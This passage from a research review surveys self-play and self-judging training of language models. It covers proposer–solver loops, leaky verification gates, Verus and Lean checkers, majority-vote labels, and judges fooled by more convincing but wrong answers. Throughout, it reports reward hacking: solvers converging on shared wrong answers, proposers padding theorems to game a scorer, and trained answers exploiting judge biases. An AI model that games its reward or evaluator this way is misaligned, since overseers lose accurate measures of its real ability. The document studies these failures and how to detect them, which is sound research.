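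The model had already been trained on a great deal of Python, and some Python programs print different things on different runs. Both could confuse the results, so Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with two whole-number variables and 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. Every valid expression has exactly one output, and the model had not been trained on the language before. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations on both tasks. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems after training.

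| Proposer scored against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Real output | Correct output | Strict | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Correct output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Correct output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
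| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, the model learned in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it. The test problems came from CRUXEval, an existing benchmark of short Python functions, so the loop's own scoring cannot explain the collapse. The same pattern appeared on two other tasks, working out a program's input from its output and writing code. With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well as one rewarded for correct answers. Pu and colleagues report one figure per run and no measure of variation across repeated runs, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.71 may be noise.

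The runs without a gate failed in two ways. When the reward was for agreement between attempts, the easiest way for the solver to earn more was to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy was close to its maximum of 1, meaning that nearly all the attempts agreed and nearly all were wrong. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so the training algorithm, which learns from differences in reward between attempts, could no longer correct the wrong answers.

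When solvers were rewarded for correct output, the answer key caused the problem. The proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set. The key recorded only one of several possible outputs, so the solver could not learn to predict it. This cannot happen in the tiny language, where solvers rewarded for correct output stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate, with no clear improvement. The tiny-language test had only 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so it is strong evidence of the fall to 0.18 but weak evidence of the gains to 0.60 and above.

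Counterintuitively, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used Python's real outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They suggest that a proposer with access to real outputs writes cleaner programs, and that a solver converges on a shared wrong answer fastest when the programs are clean. This is hard to reconcile with the success of the strict gate, which also leaves mostly clean programs in the pool. Another possible explanation is the reward formula. A proposer scored against real outputs gets the highest reward when every attempt is wrong, so once the solver's attempts start to agree on wrong answers, the proposer is rewarded for writing more problems of the kind that produce them. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

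### Small leaks in the gate

Real gates are rarely perfect, so Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the failing programs through. This share, the leak rate, is the gate's false positive rate. The gate's true positive rate stayed at 100%. They tried seven leak rates in the set-up where neither role's reward used real outputs.

A 5% leak widened the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out output-prediction problems fell only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but dropped to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

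The average score over all the validation tasks, some of which were easier or less closely related to the training, was slower to show the damage. It fell below its starting value of 0.313 only at a 70% leak. At a 40% leak it was 0.329, so a developer who compared the trained model only with the starting model would have seen a small gain and missed how far the model fell short of the strict-gate run, which averaged 0.619.

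Pu and colleagues cite a theory for fixed sets of problems, which predicts that learning won't collapse as long as a verifier accepts correct items more often than wrong ones. A gate with a 40% leak easily meets that condition, yet the run collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, in which flawed problems enter the pool and influence what the proposer writes next, which brings in more flawed problems.

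They also tested whether a leak is safer once training has settled, by introducing a 5% leak after 150 steps with a strict gate. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that kept the strict gate. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the first step, which may mean that individual runs vary widely.

The strict gate kept bad problems out, but the model also needed good new ones to keep improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored problems. Loosening the gate did not help, because the pool grew only at leak rates that made training collapse.

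### Formally verified code

Running a program shows what it does on one input. Unit tests cover a few more inputs, but a program can pass them all and still be wrong. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that should recognize prime numbers. If the only test is the number 3, a program that checks whether its input equals 3 will pass.

Wilf and colleagues replaced tests with formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Their proposer wrote the specifications, mathematical statements of what a function may receive and what it must return. The solver, a coding model with 3 billion weights, wrote each program and its proof in the programming language Rust, and a tool called Verus checked them. The software labelled each problem easy, medium, hard or impossible based on the solver's pass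 rate over ten attempts. The next proposer prompt included labelled examples and asked for a problem of a given difficulty. After each round, the researchers retrained the original model on one verified solution per problem.

They started from 274 specifications and tested the result on two separate sets of human-designed problems, MBPP and HumanEval, adapted for Verus. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that passed.

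| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, no training | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on verified solutions to the starting problems | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Adding self-written problems, keeping every solution | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Adding self-written problems, keeping only verified solutions | 25.3 | 16.2 |

Self-written problems helped only when the researchers discarded the failed solutions. Otherwise, the extra problems added almost nothing to MBPP scores and apparently lowered HumanEval scores. The figures are averages over five runs, and the differences between the last two rows are many times the variation between runs.

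The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 9.6 times, comes from a different set-up, in which the loop started from the test set's specifications. The model never saw human-written solutions, but it did practise on the test problems. On MBPP it reached 36.8%, compared with 3.8% for training without new problems. Much of that ratio is due to the weak baseline, which did worse than prompting with no training. The gains in the table are smaller but are better evidence of how the model performs on problems it has not practised on.

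More verified data did not always help. When Wilf and colleagues raised the number of proposed problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000, the MBPP score rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval score barely changed, from 14.4% to 14.3%. Verus applied equally strict checks in both cases, but the additional solutions were evidently closer to what MBPP tests. Variety also mattered. Showing the proposer the same examples in every round, rather than new ones, cut the share of unique problems from 45% to 29% and the MBPP score from 25.3% to 20.3%.

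Verus also rejects some correct programs, because no general checker for a full programming language can accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. Some correct programs are accepted only if the solver adds extra proof steps. Since a rejected solution may be correct, Wilf and colleagues trained only on accepted solutions and avoided reinforcement-learning methods that would have penalized the rejected ones.

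### Valid proofs of convoluted theorems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a self-play loop for about 200 rounds, far longer than most earlier work. They tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target problems in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a mathematical proof. Most of the problems were ordinary exercises and competition problems that software had translated into Lean.

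Their system uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that its developers had already trained to write Lean proofs. The first copy, the proposer, writes a simpler, related theorem for each target that is still unsolved. The second, the solver, makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The third, the Guide, scores each new theorem for quality. Training updates the proposer and the solver but not the Guide.

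The proposer's reward is a product,

R = R_solve × R_guide.

If the solver proves the new theorem in a share s of its attempts, R_solve is 1 − s. It is zero if every attempt fails, or if s is among the highest 30% in that round. The Guide's part is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole of R_guide to zero.

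Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75. If the Guide scores the theorem 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If another theorem has the same success rate but its conclusion joins several unrelated alternatives, the reward is 0.

To see what the Guide contributed, Bailey and colleagues removed it and rewarded the proposer for difficulty alone. The proposer drifted towards long conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". Such conclusions rose to more than 80% of its theorems, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. These theorems still qualified as good practice under the reward, because the solver could prove them only some of the time. The solver had more provable theorems to train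 on than with the Guide, and Lean had checked every proof, but the solver still solved fewer of the targets throughout the run.

The difference in targets solved was modest. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Refitting the curves to random halves of the data moves such estimates by about 1.1 points. The theorems' form changed far more, but that change is less informative because the Guide's scoring rules penalize exactly that form.

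Those rules came from Bailey and colleagues, who read the theorems from a long trial run, identified their faults, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to mark such theorems down. They also had to train the Guide on 2,048 examples from an OpenAI model before it would reliably use the right format. The "self-guidance" therefore applies human judgments about what makes a good problem, and a proposer could still score well with theorems whose faults the researchers had not noticed. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns during training.

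Other variants failed to keep supplying useful problems. A proposer with no Guide and no access to the unsolved targets produced many difficult theorems, but training on them gave no improvement over training on the targets alone. A proposer that had access to the targets but was not trained helped at first, until the solver learned to prove most of the theorems the proposer could write. Changing the solver's training algorithm made its attempts at each theorem nearly identical, so it proved each one either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

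The paper's best-known result is that the 7-billion-weight model solved more problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight version. The larger model had four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had about 1,600 (eight in each of about 200 rounds) and trained on its successes along the way. Lean checked every solution, so the result is a fair measure of how many of these problems the method can solve with a lot of computing. But the model trained on the same problems it was tested on, so the result does not show how well it would do on new theorems.

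Bailey and colleagues also report that the system solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This comparison favors self-play, because the set includes only problems that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve, and the self-play run had produced about 8 million attempts by then, against 4 million for ordinary reinforcement learning. The advantage over the full set, an estimated 7% more problems solved in the long run, is a fairer measure of the effect.

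### Majority votes in place of a checker

Much of mathematics, as people write it, has no program to run and no formal proof to check. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver's most common answer serve as the answer key. A proposer and a solver start as separate copies of the same model. The solver answers each new question ten times, and if a share p of its answers match the most common one, the proposer earns

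1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. A five-to-five split earns the full reward of 1, while nine matching answers out of ten earn 0.2. Only questions with between three and seven matching answers enter the solver's training data. The rule selects questions on which the solver is unsure, and these are the questions on which a majority vote is least reliable.

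Huang and colleagues checked the resulting labels against answers from Google's Gemini. They also compared the two-model system with a version in which one model played both roles. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which started at 42.6.

| Round | Correct labels, two models | Benchmark average, two models | Correct labels, one model | Benchmark average, one model |
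|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

Label accuracy fell from the start, but the two-model system's benchmark average kept rising until the third round, when more than half of the labels were wrong. Most of the gain came in the first round. A separate check of 200 questions per round, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference, gave label accuracies of 79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds. Accuracy falls steadily in both sets of figures, but they differ by 14 percentage points in the third round. Neither reference model is always right, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

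Falling label accuracy does not fully explain the decline in performance. A model with 0.6 billion weights got worse after its first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving with fewer than half correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety also contributes. The 50% threshold in *Beyond Model Collapse* does not apply here, because wrong answers to mathematics problems vary and do not necessarily teach the model a consistent mistake.

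Other methods that train on a model's own answers show a similar pattern. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tracked two mathematics models trained with a method called EasyRL. Over three rounds, one model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the other's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further training improved them little or made them worse.

### Human examples and documents as anchors

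One response is to add outside material. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added a small number of human examples to R-Zero. Their system, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer receives up to five of these examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and self-written questions of medium difficulty.

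Yu and colleagues also examined the questions that R-Zero's proposer wrote. A score for the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, which they attributed mainly to the added length. With R-Few, length and variety stayed stable while difficulty still rose. A developer who tracked variety and difficulty but not length would have seen an apparent recovery in R-Zero.

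On nine benchmarks, the average score of an 8-billion-weight model rose from 49.9 to 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with R-Few using 1% of the human data, and 56.7 with R-Few using 5%. A model trained on the full human collection scored 56.0. With 4 billion weights, R-Few reached 50.7, compared with 54.3 for the full collection. The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from steering the proposer, because R-Few's solver also trains directly on about 2,300 or 11,600 human questions, and the main comparison includes no model trained on those questions alone.

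In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver, but only the proposer sees the source document. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the document, and the solver tries to answer it. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts are correct. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to ask for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to write a problem about eclipses on an imaginary planet, which required the solver to reason about proportions.

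With 20,000 documents, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 44.9. When Liu and colleagues ran *Absolute Zero* and R-Zero on the same model, the scores were 40.7 and 39.5. In a comparison over the course of training, their own method scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

Keeping the documents but replacing the proposer's reward with the one from *Absolute Zero*, which is higher for harder problems, lowered the score from 44.9 to 40.7, a larger drop than removing the documents caused. So even when flawed problems are under control, the choice of reward can substantially affect how much a model learns. Using only mathematical texts gave the best mathematics scores and the worst general reasoning scores, while a general collection did the reverse.

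A document is a weaker safeguard than a proof checker. It contains information the model may lack, but the model generates the question and selects the answer from the text. No independent step confirms that the question has only one answer or that the model extracted it correctly.

Comparisons between these methods also depend on who runs the evaluations. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.5 points. Liu and colleagues' scores for R-Zero on the same seven benchmarks amount to a gain of 4.7 points. Huang and colleagues rank R-Zero above *Absolute Zero* on this model, while Liu and colleagues rank it below. The two teams evaluated some benchmarks differently, so a gap of one or two points between methods from separate papers is not good evidence that one is better.

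### What a sound checker certifies

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Wilf and colleagues state that a program accepted by formal verification is correct with respect to its specification, provided the verification software works properly.

One of their examples is a function that finds the largest number in a list. The specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and to be in the list itself. If a proposer leaves out the second requirement, a program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest value the number type allows, meets the specification, and Verus can correctly accept it. Wilf and colleagues filter new specifications by checking that they are well formed, which this one is. When a person writes a specification, we can ask whether it matches what they wanted, but with a self-play proposer there may be no intended purpose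 beyond the specification to compare it with.

The Lean experiments face a similar difficulty even though the targets came from human exercises. Translation into Lean sometimes introduces errors, so Bailey and colleagues used a language model to remove theorems that could not be proved. They instructed it to keep theorems whose premises contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. A proof of such a theorem is valid and the problem counts as solved, but the proof need not involve any of the mathematics in the original exercise. The number of such theorems among the 3,323 targets is unknown.

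A sound checker also doesn't show whether the problems it has checked are representative of those the system will meet. The Go program KataGo, for example, became stronger than any human player by training on games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) then trained opponents specifically to beat it. These opponents didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts learned to use the same method without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

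The game results KataGo trained on were accurate, but its opponents in those games played much as it did and rarely, if ever, exploited this weakness. Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

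## Experiments that test a model's own judgments against hidden answers

The scores from a model judge cannot show whether the training loop that relies on it has begun to exploit its mistakes. Researchers can check by running the loop on questions with known answers. They keep the answer key out of both the judging and the training, then use it to count how many of the answers the judge accepted are correct.

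### Self-rewarding training

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that both writes answers and grades them. The researchers first trained Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new request and scored them out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

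GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied requests. The model's win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. GPT-4 did not supply the training scores, but it also graded without an answer key, so it could have had the same weaknesses as the judge used in training.

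### An answer key hidden from the judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured those weaknesses on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In each round, the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged each answer without seeing the answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to favour an accepted answer over a rejected one. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning mode and requiring a short, fixed answer format.

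The outside check used 1,319 test questions not used in training. Averaged over three runs with different random seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved a lot. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy still did not clearly change.

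Since the model was also the judge, it might have become more lenient. Zhou ruled this out as the full explanation by having the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 test questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. In the same test, acceptance rose from 44% to 93% for a model with 8 billion weights and from 60% to 89% for one with 14 billion. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing. The ones the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, which rules out padding as the cause. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

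Zhou also repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but rewarded the model for matching the answer key. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and actual accuracy changed by less than one point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. This suggests that the judge's reward caused the gap to widen.

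The inflation appeared in only three of five runs when Zhou ran the loop with Google's Gemma-3-12B in both roles. In those three, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, with no significant change in accuracy. A developer who sees no problem in one run of a self-judging loop therefore has only weak evidence that the next run will be safe.

### The gap and its ceiling

If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, the judge's pass rate is *a*·TPR + (1 − *a*)·FPR. Subtracting *a* gives the gap between the judge and the truth:

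gap = (1 − *a*)·FPR − *a*·(1 − TPR).

Wrong answers that the judge accepts widen the gap, and correct answers that it rejects narrow it. Before training, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.209, a false positive rate of 0.651 and a true positive rate of 0.964. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. After training, the gap averaged 0.735.

The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a* because the FPR cannot exceed 1. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it if *a* is the current accuracy. Zhou's version uses the accuracy before training, so it also assumes that training does not lower accuracy. The informative result is that the loop's gap reached 0.735, close to the maximum of 0.791.

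The largest possible gap is much smaller for a model that is usually right. When Qwen3-4B could reason step by step on a related set of problems, it started with 84% correct, so the gap could be at most 0.164. After training, the gap was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model was truthful 89% of the time and the gap was slightly negative. These results limit how far the main finding applies, because developers rarely forbid a model to reason about mathematics. But a small gap does not imply a good judge. In the step-by-step experiment, the trained model's judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, and the gap was small because few answers were wrong.

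Low accuracy also occurs without any artificial restriction. Zhou had a model with 1.7 billion weights write programs for recent LiveCodeBench problems, with full reasoning. Before any training, about 30% of the programs passed hidden tests, while the share that the model itself judged correct was 27.5 percentage points higher. The effect of training also depends on how strict the judge is at the start. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong mathematics answers, and training against its judgments had a weaker effect. Zhou estimates the risk in advance by multiplying the judge's initial false positive rate by 1 − *a*, and this product ranked the settings correctly.

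### Judges from other families

An obvious remedy is to have other models judge the answers. Zhou tried this with Qwen3-4B's answers, without retraining anything. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, in the run where the panel's final rate was lowest.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
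| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although only the Qwen3-4B judge had influenced those answers. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose least, but its rate for correct answers fell from 75% to 65%, so it could barely distinguish the two. The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. It accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, averaged over all three runs.

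If the three judges erred independently, the panel would accept a wrong answer with probability 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568, or 0.47. In fact, the judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, a rate of 0.55, where independence predicts about 497. Correlation between their errors accounts for the difference of eight percentage points, but the larger problem is how lenient each judge had become on its own.

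Zhou attributes both effects to the judges all responding to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge has an FPR of 50%, so independent judges would all accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. These judges all accept one 36.5% of the time, because the plausible answers usually get past all of them (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³). If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 73%. Under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection, making more wrong answers plausible cannot lower the panel's FPR.

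Using the panel as the training reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, again with no change in accuracy. A Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

Judges can share errors even when nobody has trained a model to exploit them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items with 100 human labels each. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. No way of weighting the votes could raise that to three.

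### Committing to an answer first

Zhou next told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the proposed answer, and to reject the answer if unsure. On the 128-question subset, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge, which could still see the proposed answer, to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The system accepted the proposed answer only if the two matched, and the false positive rate fell to 1.2%.

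The subset had about 90 wrong answers, so a false positive rate of 0.012 is roughly one mistake, too few to estimate the rate precisely. A larger test on all 1,319 questions supports the figure. The judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and its false positive rate was 0.012 before training and 0.010 after. It accepted 97% of the correct answers.

The improvement follows from a bound on the judge's false positive rate. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so this rate cannot exceed its error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B got 93% of the problems right when solving them as a judge, so the bound is 0.07. A false positive rate of 0.719 is about ten times that, which shows that the proposed answer influenced the judge even though it was told to solve the problem first.

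Zhou also trained the model with the blind judge as the source of reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed essentially flat.

The experiment's conditions favoured this remedy. The judge could work through each problem and was right 93% of the time, while the answer format limited the solver to about 20% accuracy. In a loop without that limit, the judge would be wrong about as often as the solver, and two copies of one model may well make the same mistakes. Zhou notes that strongly correlated errors would weaken the guarantee.

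On the programming problems, the judge was a poor solver, and giving it more programs to choose from mostly increased its overestimate of their quality. Zhou generated 16 programs for each problem and selected the one the judge rated highest. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the pass rate on hidden tests grew from 0.20 to 0.588, while actual success rose only from 27% to 29%. Making the 1.7-billion-weight judge commit to its own solution before judging widened the gap to 0.637. For a judge with 8 billion weights, the same step narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, which essays and letters do not have.

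### How much bias a second grader shares

Under the formula from Chen and colleagues, an outside grader overstates the gain by λ times the growth in the training judge's bias *b*. Zhou's figures allow an estimate of λ. Gemma's pass rate was 0.209 × 0.971 + 0.791 × 0.764 = 0.807 before training and 0.202 × 0.969 + 0.798 × 0.918 = 0.928 afterwards. Gemma's grades would have shown a gain of 12.1 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so the overstatement was 12.8 points. The training judge's bias grew by 20.9 points over the same period, so λ is about 12.8 / 20.9 = 0.61. The table repeats the calculation for the other graders, using the rates from one run and the average accuracy over all three runs.

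| Grader | Apparent gain, percentage points | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | +20.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +19.3 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | +15.2 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +12.1 | 0.61 |
| Panel of three families | +6.6 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.8 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-4B, solving without seeing the answer | −0.8 | about 0 |

How a grader judges an answer can matter more than which company built the grader. The top and bottom Qwen3-4B rows come from the same model, but λ was 1 when it scored an answer it was shown and close to 0 when it solved the problem without seeing that answer. Gemma, which comes from a different company, still shared more than half of the bias.

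The error can also build up over a long loop. Chen and colleagues prove that if λ is not negative and every accepted change raises *b* by at least δ, the overstatement is at least λδ times the expected number of accepted changes. With a λ of 0.6, ten accepted changes that each add half a point of bias produce an overstatement of at least three points.

A shared grader may have affected the results of two published systems. In MASS, one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer, and a model that had written the practice tasks was also one of the two outside judges. The judges' scores showed gains, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's mathematical proofs were scored by a panel that included the system's own grader. The system appeared to beat a human-engineered baseline, but with that grader removed, it scored 4.03 against the baseline's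 4.08.

Open-ended writing is harder to audit because there is no answer key for estimating λ. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B by having it compare its own answers in pairs and rewarding each answer according to the share of comparisons it won. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. With GPT-4o as the judge, its summaries had a win rate of 62.8% against the original model's. Results on the summaries were similar with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but agreement between two OpenAI models does little to rule out a shared preference.

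Ou and colleagues found two biases that their loop would have exploited. Without a correction for length, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 with the correction. When they stopped swapping the order of the two answers, the judge began to favour whichever came second. The final system corrects for both biases, but these corrections would not address any other bias the judge shares with GPT-4o, such as a preference for a certain tone.

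### Agreement as the reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested rewards for agreement on existing mathematics problems, with no model proposing new ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that reached the majority answer earned a reward of 1. The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning from the correct answers and tested both on separate competition problems.

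On two of the three training sets, training with the majority reward reached about the same peak accuracy as training with correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, test accuracy at first rose just as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the final accuracy reached with correct answers, then collapsed. On all three sets, the peak with the majority reward was about double the model's starting accuracy.

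After the collapse, the model answered almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. The agreement score jumped just as test accuracy fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have mistaken the collapse for a large improvement.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid this:

- They used a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO, to decide when to stop.
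- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Training was then stable and reached similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data. Selecting problems by how often the model agreed with itself worked for this, so it needed no answer key.

The fixed labels succeeded even though they contained all the original model's mistakes. With these labels, the model could no longer raise its reward by changing what counted as correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests the cause more directly. With majority-vote labels, the model's accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the labels had been getting less accurate before the fall. When the researchers used an answer key to remove only the wrong labels, training stayed stable.

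### Gains without an answer key

Self-judgment does not always fail. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, gave Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and programming, with no answers, outside teacher or tools. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and then checked every solution in three ways:

- It guessed the question from the solution and checked that the guess matched the real question.
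- It looked for errors of fact and logic.
- It judged whether the final answer was correct.

The model repeated each check five times, discarded any solution that was rejected even once, and trained on the rest. The checks only filtered the training data and did not provide a reward signal.

Lee and Liang used separate validation problems to choose which version of each model to report, then tested that version on benchmarks with known answers or executable tests. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 8.4 points on two mathematics benchmarks, 5.6 on two science benchmarks and 4.2 on two programming benchmarks. The paper's headline figures of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 are the sums of the two gains in each subject. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 59.3% to 69.3%, or three more problems out of 30, averaged over ten attempts. The models with 0.6 and 8 billion weights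 also improved on average in all three subjects, though the smaller one got slightly worse on one science benchmark.

The filter was necessary, at least in programming, where training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. In mathematics, the three-part check gave an average gain of 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 for a simple question about correctness repeated five times under the same unanimous rule. The full procedure uses more judgments, so its advantage may come partly from the extra chances to reject a solution.

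In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a judge along with the proposer and the solver. A judge trained on its own scores could reinforce its mistakes. They avoided this by using pairs of answers whose ranking they could predict from how the models had produced them. The solver's answer to a task ranked above the proposer's, because only the solver had been trained to answer. An answer assembled from solved subtasks ranked above the solver's single attempt at the whole task.

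Claude Opus 4.8, which was not part of the loop, checked these assumptions. It chose the solver's answer over the proposer's in 88% of decided comparisons at first, falling to about 66% as the tasks became harder. It chose the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, but 70% to 80% of the time later. The loop still improved, even though one of its two sources of labels was mostly wrong by this measure for the first three rounds.

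Over ten rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With the judge frozen, the scores reached 52.7 and 16.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against the original judge, and updating the judge helped more on open-ended benchmarks than on checkable ones.

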